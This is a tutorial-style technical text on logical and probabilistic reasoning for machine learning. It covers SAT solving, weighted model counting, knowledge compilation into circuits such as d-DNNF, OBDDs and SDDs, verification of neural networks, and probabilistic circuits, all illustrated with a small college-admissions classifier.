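# Probabilistic and logical reasoning for machine learning, and automated reasoning for explaining and verifying learned models

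## Learned models, logic and probability: the basic ideas

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that studies algorithms for deriving guaranteed conclusions from a precise description of a system. Chip designers and software engineers have used it for decades to find faults that testing misses. In machine learning, by contrast, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model fits a set of examples, and developers have traditionally judged the model by its results on further examples. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also applied automated reasoning to learned models to compute exact probabilities from them, make them obey known rules, and prove or refute claims about how they behave.

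### A trained classifier as a function

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class, such as "admit" or "reject". Once training has fixed its parameters, it is a function that gives each possible input exactly one output, however many parameters it has. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) gives the example of a naive Bayes classifier, which is a simple probabilistic model. This classifier computes the probability of pregnancy from the results of three medical tests and returns "positive" if that probability reaches a threshold. The tests have eight possible combinations of results, and the classifier's output for each is yes or no. Although it calculates with probabilities, it therefore computes a Boolean function, meaning one whose inputs and output are all truth values.

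The running example is a small college-admissions classifier. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, obtained it from a Bayesian network, a model that describes how variables depend on one another. It has four yes-or-no features: E (the applicant passed the entrance exam), F (the applicant is applying for the first time), W (work experience) and G (a high grade average). It admits an applicant exactly when

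E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ G)

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words, everyone must pass the exam, and first-time applicants also need work experience or high grades. Four features make 16 possible inputs. The eight without E fail at once, and of the eight with E only one fails, the first-time applicant with neither experience nor grades. The classifier therefore admits 7 of the 16. One of the seven is the applicant with all four features true, whose admission will need explaining later.

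A single input, with E and F true and W and G false, refutes the claim that the classifier admits everybody who passes the exam. Random testing could miss it. With the feature probabilities introduced below, such applicants make up 12.6% of the total, so a random sample of ten contains none of them about a quarter of the time. Rarer faults are harder to find. If a model fails on one input in a million, a random test set of 10,000 inputs will miss the failure about 99 times in 100. Testing on a sample estimates how often a model errs on inputs like those in the sample, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set. However, a proof concerns only the function, so no proof about the admissions formula can show that the college's policy is sensible or that its clerks recorded the exam results correctly.

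Darwiche describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two small neural networks had similar test accuracy but differed greatly in robustness. Both networks learned to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. They had the same architecture, and only the random seed for training was different. They scored 98.18% and 96.93% on test images. The researchers then converted each network into a logical circuit with identical input-output behaviour and used it to compute how many pixels one must flip to change the classification, averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The averages were 11.77 pixels for the first network and 3.62 for the second. A test set cannot give these averages exactly. However, almost all of the possible images look like noise and not like digits, so the averages mostly describe inputs that no user would supply. A claim about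 robustness must therefore specify which inputs it covers, such as all images or only those close to a real digit.

### Formulas and the programs that solve them

The admissions rule is a Boolean formula. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as W or ¬F, and a clause is a set of literals joined by "or". A formula that joins clauses by "and" is in conjunctive normal form, the usual input format for solvers. The admissions formula has this form, with the two clauses E and (¬F ∨ W ∨ G). An assignment gives every variable a truth value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. Logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model" of the formula, so "model counting" means counting satisfying assignments, not learned models.

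The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and a SAT solver is a program that does this. A solver can prove a claim about all inputs by searching for a counterexample and finding none. To check that nobody is admitted without passing the exam, one adds ¬E to the admissions formula. The result, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ G) ∧ ¬E, has no satisfying assignment, so no counterexample exists and the claim holds for all 16 inputs. To check that everyone who passes is admitted, one searches for an input with E true that the classifier rejects. The solver finds one, the first-time applicant with neither experience nor grades.

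Many learned models work on numbers, for which truth values alone do not suffice. The most common building block of a neural network is a unit that multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the total z through a simple non-linear function. In a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") that function is max(0, z): negative totals become zero and positive ones pass unchanged. With the features coded as 0 and 1, one such unit is enough to reproduce the admissions rule:

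h = max(0, F − W − G)

s = E − h − 0.5, and the network admits when s > 0.

The unit h equals 1 for a first-time applicant with neither experience nor high grades, and 0 otherwise. The score s is positive exactly when E is 1 and h is 0.

Now let G be a grade average on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no. For a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has no work experience, h is 1 − G and s is G − 0.5, so the network admits when the average exceeds 0.5. No program can list all the inputs, because there are infinitely many. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can still decide questions about them, because it accepts formulas that mix Boolean logic with arithmetic. It can split each ReLU unit into two cases, one where z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, and one where z ≥ 0 and the output is z. Once a case is chosen for every unit, the whole network is a set of linear equations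 and inequalities, which are easy to solve. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Much of the design of neural network verifiers, which prove or refute claims about a network over a region of inputs, is meant to avoid checking every combination.

### Probabilities over the inputs

Satisfiability does not depend on how common an input is. Measuring how often something happens requires a probability distribution. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every complete combination of values, here to each of the 16 kinds of applicant. Most calculations with it use two rules, as Peharz (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*. The sum rule gives the marginal probability of some features by adding up the joint probabilities over all values of the others. The product rule gives the conditional probability of A once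 one has learned B, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Two events are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and then P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B). If only the probabilities 0 and 1 are allowed, these rules reduce to ordinary propositional logic.

Let the four admissions features be independent for now, with P(E) = 0.6, P(F) = 0.5, P(W) = 0.4 and P(G) = 0.3. The probability of each applicant is then a product of four numbers. The seven admitted kinds are these:

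| E | F | W | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |

They add up to 0.474, the probability that the classifier admits a random applicant. The four rows with G true add up to 0.18. The probability of high grades among admitted applicants is therefore 0.18 / 0.474, or about 0.38, compared with 0.3 among all applicants.

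This sum is an instance of weighted model counting. In *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, Fichte and Hecher (2025) define the weight of a satisfying assignment as the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted count as the sum of the weights of all satisfying assignments. If E weighs 0.6 and ¬E weighs 0.4, and the literals of the other features are also weighted by their probabilities, the total is the probability 0.474. If every literal weighs 1, the total is the plain count, 7.

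Independence is seldom realistic, since first-time applicants may well be younger and have worked less. Weighted counting can handle dependence too. Darwiche explains a reduction that adds a new Boolean variable to the formula for each number in a Bayesian network. The variable is true exactly when that number is a factor in the probability of the current assignment. Its positive literal has that number as its weight, and every other literal has weight 1. The weight of each satisfying assignment then equals its joint probability, so weighted counting on the formula can answer questions about probabilities in the network.

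A classifier alone cannot answer most such questions. A neural network trained to predict a class from features estimates only the conditional distribution of the class given the features. As Peharz points out, the network offers no meaningful way to predict one missing feature from the others. Doing so requires a model of the joint distribution, and for most such models, exact marginal and conditional probabilities take a great deal of computation.

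### Why the questions are hard, and why solvers often succeed

The table for four features is short enough to write out. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows, so for the 256 pixels of the digit images, the number of rows has 78 digits. A central open question in computer science is whether some method always avoids this growth.

Satisfiability (SAT) belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For SAT, checking a proposed assignment only requires evaluating the formula. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023), SAT was also the first problem proved to be NP-complete, by Cook and Levin. This means that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into SAT, so a fast method for every SAT formula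 would yield fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems that people have tried for decades to solve quickly, without success. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Counting looks harder still. One satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but no single assignment proves that it has exactly 5,012 of them. Such counting problems form the class #P (read "sharp P"), and counting satisfying assignments is complete for it. Fichte and Hecher note that counting remains hard even for formulas with at most two literals in each clause, for which satisfiability is easy. They illustrate the difficulty with a small example. The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) has 3 × 3 = 9 satisfying assignments, because three of the four settings of a and b satisfy the first clause, three of the four settings of c and d satisfy the second,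 and the clauses share no variable. For (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c), each clause is again true in three quarters of all cases, but multiplying gives 9/16 when the correct share is 5/8, because both clauses depend on b. In a large formula, nearly every clause shares variables with others. Compiling the formula into a suitable circuit separates the parts so that multiplication becomes valid again.

Some questions combine searching and counting. Darwiche lists four in order of difficulty, and the admissions formula can illustrate them. The first is whether the classifier admits any input, and it does. The second is whether it admits the majority of inputs, and it does not, since it admits only 7 of 16. The third is whether there is a value of E for which it admits the majority of combinations of the other variables. There is, since with E true it admits 7 of 8. The fourth is whether this holds for the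 majority of the values of E, and it does not, since it holds for only one of the two. Each question has a counterpart in probabilistic reasoning. The third corresponds to finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the others, and the fourth to computing the probability that a decision will stand after further observations.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) observes that, in practice, SAT solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware and software verification with millions of variables and clauses. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver picks a value for a variable and then sets any values this forces, since when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last must be true. If this produces a contradiction, the solver traces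 which earlier choices caused it, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. The new clause rules out every later branch that would have reached the same contradiction. Sometimes the solver does not need to choose any values. For example, the question of whether any first-time applicant with neither experience nor grades gets in already sets F true and W and G false. These values make the clause (¬F ∨ W ∨ G) false, so the answer is "no".

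It is still unclear why CDCL works so well on industrial formulas. Singh and colleagues review the existing explanations and find them all inadequate. The ratio of clauses to variables predicts difficulty for random formulas but hardly for industrial ones. Formulas whose graph of variables and clauses is narrow are provably easy, but many real formulas with wide graphs are easy too. Industrial formulas also tend to form loosely connected clusters, which seems to help, but there are strong counterexamples to any theory based on that alone. Singh and colleagues propose that a solver succeeds when it can work through a formula chunk by chunk, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has derived. They prove that such formulas have short proofs of unsatisfiability, and that this class of formulas includes certain circuit-checking problems for floating-point addition. The result assumes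 an idealised solver that makes the right choices, so it leaves much of real solvers' success unexplained. CDCL also provably takes exponential time on some small, simple formulas, such as those stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon to a hole.

So nobody can tell from a formula's size whether a solver will finish. Formulas that encode neural networks may lack whatever makes formulas for chip designs easy to solve, and researchers have to find out by experiment how large a network a solver can handle.

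### Three uses of reasoning

Darwiche distinguishes three roles for logic in AI, the first of which is as a basis for computation. One translates a question about a probability distribution into a question about a Boolean formula, compiles the formula into a circuit on which counting is fast, and uses the circuit to compute the answer. A related approach learns the distribution directly as a circuit, so that marginal and conditional probabilities can be computed quickly.

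The second role is learning from data combined with prior knowledge. Darwiche's example is a computer science department with four courses: probability, logic, AI and knowledge representation. Students must take probability or logic, AI requires probability, and knowledge representation requires AI or logic. These rules allow 9 of the 16 combinations of courses. A distribution learned from enrolment records alone may give some probability to the other seven, but one learned over a circuit for the rules gives them exactly zero. Only the split of probability among the nine then has to be learned from the data. Similar constraints apply to the outputs of neural networks and language models.

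In the third role, the learned model is the object of study. One may ask which features of the all-true applicant guarantee her admission whatever the others are; a minimal set of such features is an abductive explanation. One may also ask how many features would have to change to change the decision, or whether the whole classifier has some property, for instance that better grades never hurt. Checking that property for the admissions formula means searching for an applicant whom the classifier admits with G false and rejects with G true. None exists, because G occurs in the formula only without a negation. Nobody can check this by inspection for a trained network with thousands of units, so a solver has to search for a counterexample.

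## Compiling a logical formula into a circuit that can count

A SAT solver starts a new search for each question about a formula. Someone who has thousands of questions about the same formula, or who needs counts and probabilities, can instead use knowledge compilation, which rewrites the formula once into a restricted kind of logical circuit. Many kinds of questions then take time polynomial, and often linear, in the size of the circuit. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) describe the aim as pushing as much work as possible into the first phase, so that the time it takes is spread over all the later questions.

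The admissions rule E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ G) shows what the rewriting achieves. With the probabilities used before, the three alternatives in the brackets have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. They add up to 1.2, which cannot be a probability, because the sum counts some applicants more than once. An equivalent way to write the bracket is

¬F ∨ (F ∧ W) ∨ (F ∧ ¬W ∧ G).

No applicant satisfies two of these branches, so their probabilities add up to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.79. The exam variable E does not occur in the bracket and is independent of the other features, so P(admit) = 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.474. The table of seven admitted applicants gave the same result, but as the number of features increases, the rewritten formula often grows much more slowly than such a table.

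### Which property makes which question easy

Compilers start from negation normal form (NNF). An NNF circuit is a graph of AND and OR gates whose inputs are literals or the constants true and false, so negation applies only to variables. Any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be converted to NNF while at most doubling in size. The conversion alone makes nothing easier, because formulas in conjunctive normal form are already NNF circuits and deciding their satisfiability is NP-complete. Three further properties make counting easier.

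A circuit is decomposable if the children of each AND gate share no variables. Checking satisfiability then takes one pass from the inputs upwards. An OR gate is satisfiable if at least one child is. An AND gate is satisfiable if all its children are, because solutions for separate variables never conflict. This last step can fail without decomposability. For example, A and ¬A are each satisfiable, but A ∧ ¬A is not. Replacing some variables with constants before the check leaves the circuit decomposable, so we can find out whether anybody gets in without the exam by setting E to false and checking whether the circuit is satisfiable.

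Counting also needs determinism, which means at most one child of each OR gate is true for any complete input. The original bracket ¬F ∨ W ∨ G did not have this property until it was rewritten. In a decomposable and deterministic circuit, AND gates multiply the counts of their children and OR gates add them. The count also shows whether a formula with n variables is true for every input, because it equals 2ⁿ only in that case.

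The third property, smoothness, requires all children of an OR gate to contain the same variables. If every literal in the rewritten bracket has the value 1, its three branches give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the bracket has seven satisfying assignments. The branch ¬F doesn't contain W or G, so it stands for four assignments. Adding (W ∨ ¬W) ∧ (G ∨ ¬G) to it makes its count 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The second branch needs only (G ∨ ¬G), which makes its count 2. The third branch has a count of 1, so the total is 7. The probability calculation was correct without this padding because the weights of W and ¬W add up to 1, as do those of G and ¬G.

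The padding is needed again to compute the probability that an applicant is admitted and has high grades. Setting the weight of ¬G to zero turns (G ∨ ¬G) into a factor of 0.3. The branches become 0.15, 0.06 and 0.09, which sum to 0.30, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. According to Darwiche, smoothing a circuit takes at most quadratic time, and weighted counting on the smoothed circuit takes linear time.

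### Decision diagrams and the price of convenience

Circuits that are both decomposable and deterministic are called d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. Other forms add restrictions that allow more operations.

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests one variable at a time, in the same order on every path. Darwiche and Hirth (2022) draw the admissions classifier in this form in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*. With the order E, F, W, G, four tests are enough. An applicant without E fails, and one with E but not F succeeds. If the applicant has both E and F, the diagram tests W and, if W is false, G. These paths are the three branches of the rewritten bracket. Each test on a variable X corresponds to the circuit fragment (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β), which is deterministic because X cannot be both true and false.

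A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on whole formulas instead of single variables. For any input, exactly one of the formulas at a branch is true. A fixed binary tree over the variables determines how the circuit may divide them. OBDDs are the special case in which this tree splits off one variable at a time. SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs for the same function.

Darwiche and Marquis compare such forms by succinctness. One form is at least as succinct as another if every circuit in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. The table lists the more succinct forms first and assumes that SDDs being combined use the same tree, and OBDDs the same variable order.

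| Form | Questions answered in polynomial time | Ways of combining two circuits in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable only (DNNF) | Satisfiability, listing solutions | OR |
| d-DNNF | Also validity and counting | Neither AND nor OR, unless P = NP |
| SDD | Also equivalence | AND, OR |
| OBDD | The same as for an SDD | AND, OR |

They advise listing the operations an application needs and choosing the most succinct form that supports them all. For computing probabilities from a single formula, that form is d-DNNF. Needing to check whether two classifiers always agree is a reason to accept a larger SDD or OBDD. SDDs can also answer harder questions that combine searching and counting, such as whether some value of E gets most applicants admitted. This too takes linear time if the tree keeps E apart from the other features.

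*Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026) notes that the existing compilers c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD all produce a restricted form of d-DNNF in which every OR gate is a test on one variable. This restriction follows from how the compilers search.

### How a compiler works

Consider a formula in which each clause shares a variable with the next:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (c ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e).

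Suppose the compiler first splits on c. If c is true, the two middle clauses hold, and (a ∨ b) and (d ∨ e) remain. These share no variables, so the compiler treats them as independent components. Each has 3 solutions, so together they have 3 × 3 = 9. If c is false, b and d must be true, while a and e are free, which gives 4 more solutions. The formula is therefore satisfied by 13 of the 32 possible assignments. The split on c becomes a deterministic OR gate, and the separation into components becomes a decomposable AND gate.

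Caching saves further work. If the compiler starts with variable a instead, setting a and then b to true leaves (c ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e). Setting a to false forces b to be true and leaves the same two clauses. The compiler builds a circuit for them once and connects both branches to it, so the result is a graph rather than a tree. A chain of 100 variables has about 9 × 10²⁰ satisfying assignments, but a compiler that works from left to right has to process only about a hundred different remaining formulas.

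Splitting the formula can itself take a lot of computation. To separate two parts that share k variables, the compiler may need a case for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of those variables' values. The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on choosing variables whose removal splits the formula into independent parts early.

Model counters, which only count solutions, search in the same way but keep a number where a compiler keeps a circuit. Huang and Darwiche showed that recording a model counter's search yields a compiler, and Dsharp was built this way from the counter sharpSAT. Two OBDDs or two SDDs can also be combined with AND or OR, so a compiler can make a small diagram for each input and work upwards through the formula gate by gate. This method suits neural networks, which already consist of connected units.

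### From a Bayesian network to a weighted count

The reduction from Bayesian networks to weighted counting, which adds a new variable for each number in the network, also applies to the admissions example. Suppose work experience depends on whether an applicant has applied before, and that 20% of first-time applicants and 60% of repeat applicants have it. The overall probability of W is still 0.4. The network now contains ten numbers: two each for E, F and G, and four for W given F. For the probability of W given F, the reduction adds the condition that a new variable P is true exactly when F ∧ W is true. The literal P has weight 0.2, and ¬P has weight 1. The reduction adds similar conditions for the other nine numbers.

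For the applicant with all four features, the four matching new variables are true, and the weight of the assignment is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018, her joint probability. Joining these conditions to the admissions rule and counting with weights gives

P(admit) = 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.432.

The dependence lowers the admission probability from 0.474 because first-time applicants, who need experience or grades, now have less experience. One attaches weights to the literals of the compiled circuit, which itself contains no probabilities, so new estimates require another pass through the circuit but no new compilation. Probabilistic circuits instead have weights on their sums, and an algorithm can learn these weights directly from data.

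Darwiche reports that reductions of this kind are the state of the art for some networks, including those with many probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They also work well when one variable matters only for certain values of another. More refined versions write such facts into the formula, so the compiler can use them to skip whole branches.

### Replacing a classifier with a circuit

Chan and Darwiche applied compilation to a learned classifier in 2003. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features are independent once the class is known, so each feature value adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. The decision depends only on whether the total reaches a threshold. For example, the pregnancy classifier with three tests reduces to a rule without probabilities, in which the result is "positive" if the scan is positive or if the blood and urine tests both are.

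A neural unit with a step activation, which outputs 1 if its weighted total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, has the same form. The admissions rule is itself such a unit:

3E − F + W + G ≥ 3.

A compiler can go through the features in order and record the running total. Without E, the remaining features can add at most 2, so the answer is already "reject". With E and without F, the total is 3, and no later feature can lower it. Partial inputs with the same running total at the same point lead to the same node. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows that with integer weights, the OBDD has at most on the order of n × S nodes, where n is the number of inputs and S is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With arbitrary weights, few totals may coincide, and the general bound is on the order of 2^(n/2).

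Rounding the weights makes compilation practical but makes the units somewhat less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained single units with 256 inputs to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. The units averaged about 97.8% accuracy on test images with weights rounded to one decimal digit, and 98.6% with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten compilation attempts ran out of memory. A circuit compiled from a rounded unit matches that unit exactly, but its output can differ from the original unit's.

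To compile a whole network, they connected the circuits of its units as the units were connected and turned the result into an SDD. Their networks for images of 16 by 16 pixels had two layers of small filters and one output unit. The one that separated 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate and gave an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The SDDs of the two networks for the digits 1 and 2, whose robustness differed so much, had only 3,653 and 440 edges. These circuits involved no rounding. The SDD of the 0-versus-1 network also showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image could never affect the network's output. Finding such unused inputs is NP-hard for a network in general but takes linear time on an SDD.

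These circuits are small largely because each filter in the networks reads only a few neighbouring values. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied binarised neural networks, whose weights and unit outputs are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. Each hidden unit is then equivalent to a condition that at least k of its n literals are true, which has an OBDD with on the order of (n − k) × k nodes. The difficulty lies in combining the units. The table shows their results from compiling networks that classify all ten digits, covering every possible input.

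| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.23% | 288 | near 0 s |
| 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.14% | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 152,830,875 | about 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | none | stopped after 8 hours |

None of the networks that they compiled in full was accurate enough to be useful. They had more success when they covered only the images within a few pixel flips of a given one. Compiling a network with 784 inputs, 180 hidden units and 88.23% accuracy took 238 seconds on average for all images within six flips. That region holds about 3 × 10¹⁴ of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. A network with only 100 inputs but a hidden layer of 100 units ran out of memory at six flips for all ten test images, so the difficulty does not depend on the number of inputs alone. Weights with more bits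 also make compilation harder, and according to *QVIP* (2022), decision diagrams can hardly extend to networks with several bits per weight.

Random forests, which classify by a vote among decision trees, are easier to write as formulas. *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) describes each path through a tree by the feature values it requires and adds a condition that enough trees vote for a class. Its toy forest has three trees that test whether a fruit is sweet, green or round. The forest's combined rule for bananas is "not round". The formula also shows that the forest assigns one of the eight possible fruits to two classes and another to none.

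This can also work with numerical features. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives a decision tree that compares age and body mass index with a few thresholds. These split age into three intervals and body mass index into four, giving 12 cases, and the tree treats all patients within a case alike. Compiling the formula for a large forest can still require a lot of computation.

### Formulas with no small circuit

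A poor variable order can make a circuit needlessly large. For the formula (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (x₂₀ ∧ y₂₀), an OBDD that tests each x just before its partner y needs 40 tests. If it tests all the x variables first, it needs a separate node for each of the more than a million combinations of their values, because each combination leaves a different condition on the y variables. Finding the best order is NP-hard. The size of an SDD can likewise range from linear to exponential, depending on its tree.

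Some functions have a small d-DNNF circuit but no small OBDD under any variable order. A more succinct form helps in such cases, but probably no form that allows fast clause checks keeps every formula small. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result about representations in which one can check in polynomial time whether a clause follows. In any such representation, some formulas must grow more than polynomially unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which researchers consider very unlikely. Giving the compiler unlimited time would not help, because the limit is on the size of its output.

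Compilers run out of time or memory on many formulas that do have a manageable circuit. In 2020, Darwiche considered the lack of better compilers the main bottleneck and thought that work on them lagged behind the theory of circuits. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) presents dkc, which it describes as the first compiler to spread this work over several machines. This is difficult because the machines must share pieces of an unfinished circuit. In the paper's experiments, dkc compiled formulas that the best single-machine compilers could not.

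Compilation is also unnecessary for some questions. Shi and colleagues point out that a SAT solver can find how many pixels one must flip to change a single decision, while an average over all images requires counting. The solver can stop at its first counterexample without representing the rest of the function, so it can handle larger networks.

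## Probabilistic circuits and the questions they answer exactly

A probabilistic circuit represents a joint distribution directly, whereas a compiled logical circuit needs weights on its literals to do so. It is a graph of simple distributions, products and weighted sums that computes the probability of any complete input. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck proposed the name in *Probabilistic Circuits*, an unfinished manuscript from 2020, to cover several kinds of model that researchers had developed separately.

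### Three kinds of node

An input node, or leaf, holds a distribution over one variable or a few, such as the probability that W is true or, for a numerical feature, a normal distribution. A product node treats its children as independent and multiplies their values. A sum node computes θ₁p₁(x) + θ₂p₂(x) + …, where the pᵢ are its children and the weights θᵢ are not negative. If the weights of every sum node add up to 1, as they do below, a sum node describes a mixed population in which θᵢ is the share of group i.

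In the admissions example, all four features were independent at first. Suppose now that the applicants come from two groups of equal size. In one group, 70% have work experience and 50% have high grades. In the other, only 10% have experience and 10% have high grades. Within each group the two features are independent. The circuit for them is

m(W, G) = 0.5 · p₁(W) · p₁(G) + 0.5 · p₂(W) · p₂(G),

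and the whole distribution is p(E) · p(F) · m(W, G), with P(E) = 0.6 and P(F) = 0.5 as before.

Overall, P(W) is still 0.4 and P(G) is still 0.3. But the probability that an applicant has both is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.18, whereas it would be 0.12 if W and G were independent. So a sum of products can represent dependence even though each product assumes independence. The applicant with all four features now has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.054, up from 0.036.

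As in logical circuits, a circuit is decomposable if the children of each product node share no variables, and smooth if the children of each sum node all contain the same variables. The circuit above has both properties.

### Why one pass gives any marginal

A marginal probability that leaves out 50 yes-or-no features is a sum of about 10¹⁵ joint probabilities. A smooth and decomposable circuit can compute it without adding those terms one by one.

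Let u stand for the unwanted variables and v for the others. At a sum node,

Σᵤ Σᵢ θᵢ pᵢ(v, u) = Σᵢ θᵢ Σᵤ pᵢ(v, u),

because the order of addition does not matter. Smoothness guarantees that every child contains the same unwanted variables, so the same inner sum applies to each. At a product node with two children, decomposability splits u into u₁ and u₂, and v into v₁ and v₂, so that

Σᵤ p₁(v₁, u₁) · p₂(v₂, u₂) = (Σᵤ₁ p₁(v₁, u₁)) · (Σᵤ₂ p₂(v₂, u₂)).

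In both cases the summation over u moves from a node to its children. Repeating this step moves it down to the leaves, where the probabilities in a leaf for a single unwanted variable add up to 1. The algorithm therefore sets those leaves to 1 and evaluates the circuit once from the leaves upwards, in time linear in the number of edges. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums, and the same argument holds if the integrals at the leaves can be computed.

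Computing the probability that an applicant with work experience has high grades takes two such passes. Setting the leaves for E and F to 1 gives P(W and G) = 0.18. Also setting the leaf for G to 1 gives P(W) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The answer is 0.18 / 0.4 = 0.45, compared with 0.3 for applicants in general.

Peharz shows that we can also build a new circuit for the conditional distribution by keeping the same graph and changing the weights. Once we know an applicant has experience, the first group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.875, and the second group's falls to 0.125. The probability of high grades is then 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1, which is again 0.45. Similar passes compute means and covariances.

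The method can fail if the circuit lacks either property. Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves for the same variable, p₁(W) and p₂(W). Its value is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 when W is true and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 when W is false, so the correct sum is 0.34, but setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. If a sum node is not smooth, a child that lacks an unwanted variable contributes too little, as in the earlier count that gave 3 instead of 7.

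Choi and colleagues also prove the converse. If this method gives correct marginals on a graph for every choice of weights and leaf distributions, the graph must be smooth and decomposable. Some other fast method might still work for a particular circuit that isn't smooth and decomposable. Smoothness is easier to restore than decomposability, using the same padding as in a logical circuit. But for continuous variables with an unlimited range, the padding can produce an infinite total.

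### Finding the most probable input

Another common question is which complete input has the highest probability. Replacing each sum with a maximum and evaluating the circuit as before can give the wrong answer when several groups contribute to the same input.

Suppose the probability of high grades in the first group of applicants is 0.51 instead of 0.5, and we want the more probable grades for an applicant with work experience. The largest single contribution is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.1785, from members of the first group with high grades, so the method predicts high grades. But the second group adds only 0.005, for a total of 0.1835. For applicants without high grades, the two groups contribute 0.1715 and 0.045, for a total of 0.2165, so the correct prediction is that the applicant does not have high grades.

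Determinism removes the problem. If at most one child of a sum node is non-zero for any complete input, the sum equals its largest term, and the maximum can move down to the leaves just as the summation did. The original distribution, with 0.5 in the first group, has a deterministic circuit that splits on W:

m(W, G) = 0.4 · [W] · q₁(G) + 0.6 · [¬W] · q₂(G).

Here [W] is 1 if W is true and 0 otherwise, q₁ gives high grades a probability of 0.45, and q₂ gives them 0.2. The largest values in the two branches are 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the most common combination is no experience and no high grades.

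Such a conversion is easy for two features, but it can exponentially increase the size of a larger circuit. Choi and colleagues cite a proof that some functions have a small circuit for marginals but no small circuit on which the maximum method works. They show that the reverse also happens, because the maximum method needs determinism but only a weaker form of decomposability. Both results assume that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

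One may also want the most probable values of only some variables, summing over the rest. This requires marginal determinism, which means that at most one child of each sum node can be non-zero once the chosen variables have values. The circuit that splits on W has this property for W but not for G, since both branches can be non-zero when G is true. If a circuit has the property for every choice of variables and gives every input positive probability, it can only represent a distribution in which all the features are independent.

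With continuous variables, the point of highest density can be a poor guess even when it is computed correctly. Peharz gives the example of a mixture with 99.9% of its probability in a broad peak around −10 and 0.1% in an extremely narrow peak at 9. The density is highest at 9 because that peak is so narrow, but almost every sample lies near −10. If the aim is to be close to the true value on average, the mean of −9.981 is a much better guess.

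### Vtrees and questions about two circuits

The probability of admission, P(admit), is the expectation of the classifier f under the distribution p over applicants, where f is 1 for an admitted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. This expectation is the sum of p(x) · f(x) over all inputs x. Even with a good circuit for each function, the sum is easy to compute only if the two circuits divide up the variables in the same way.

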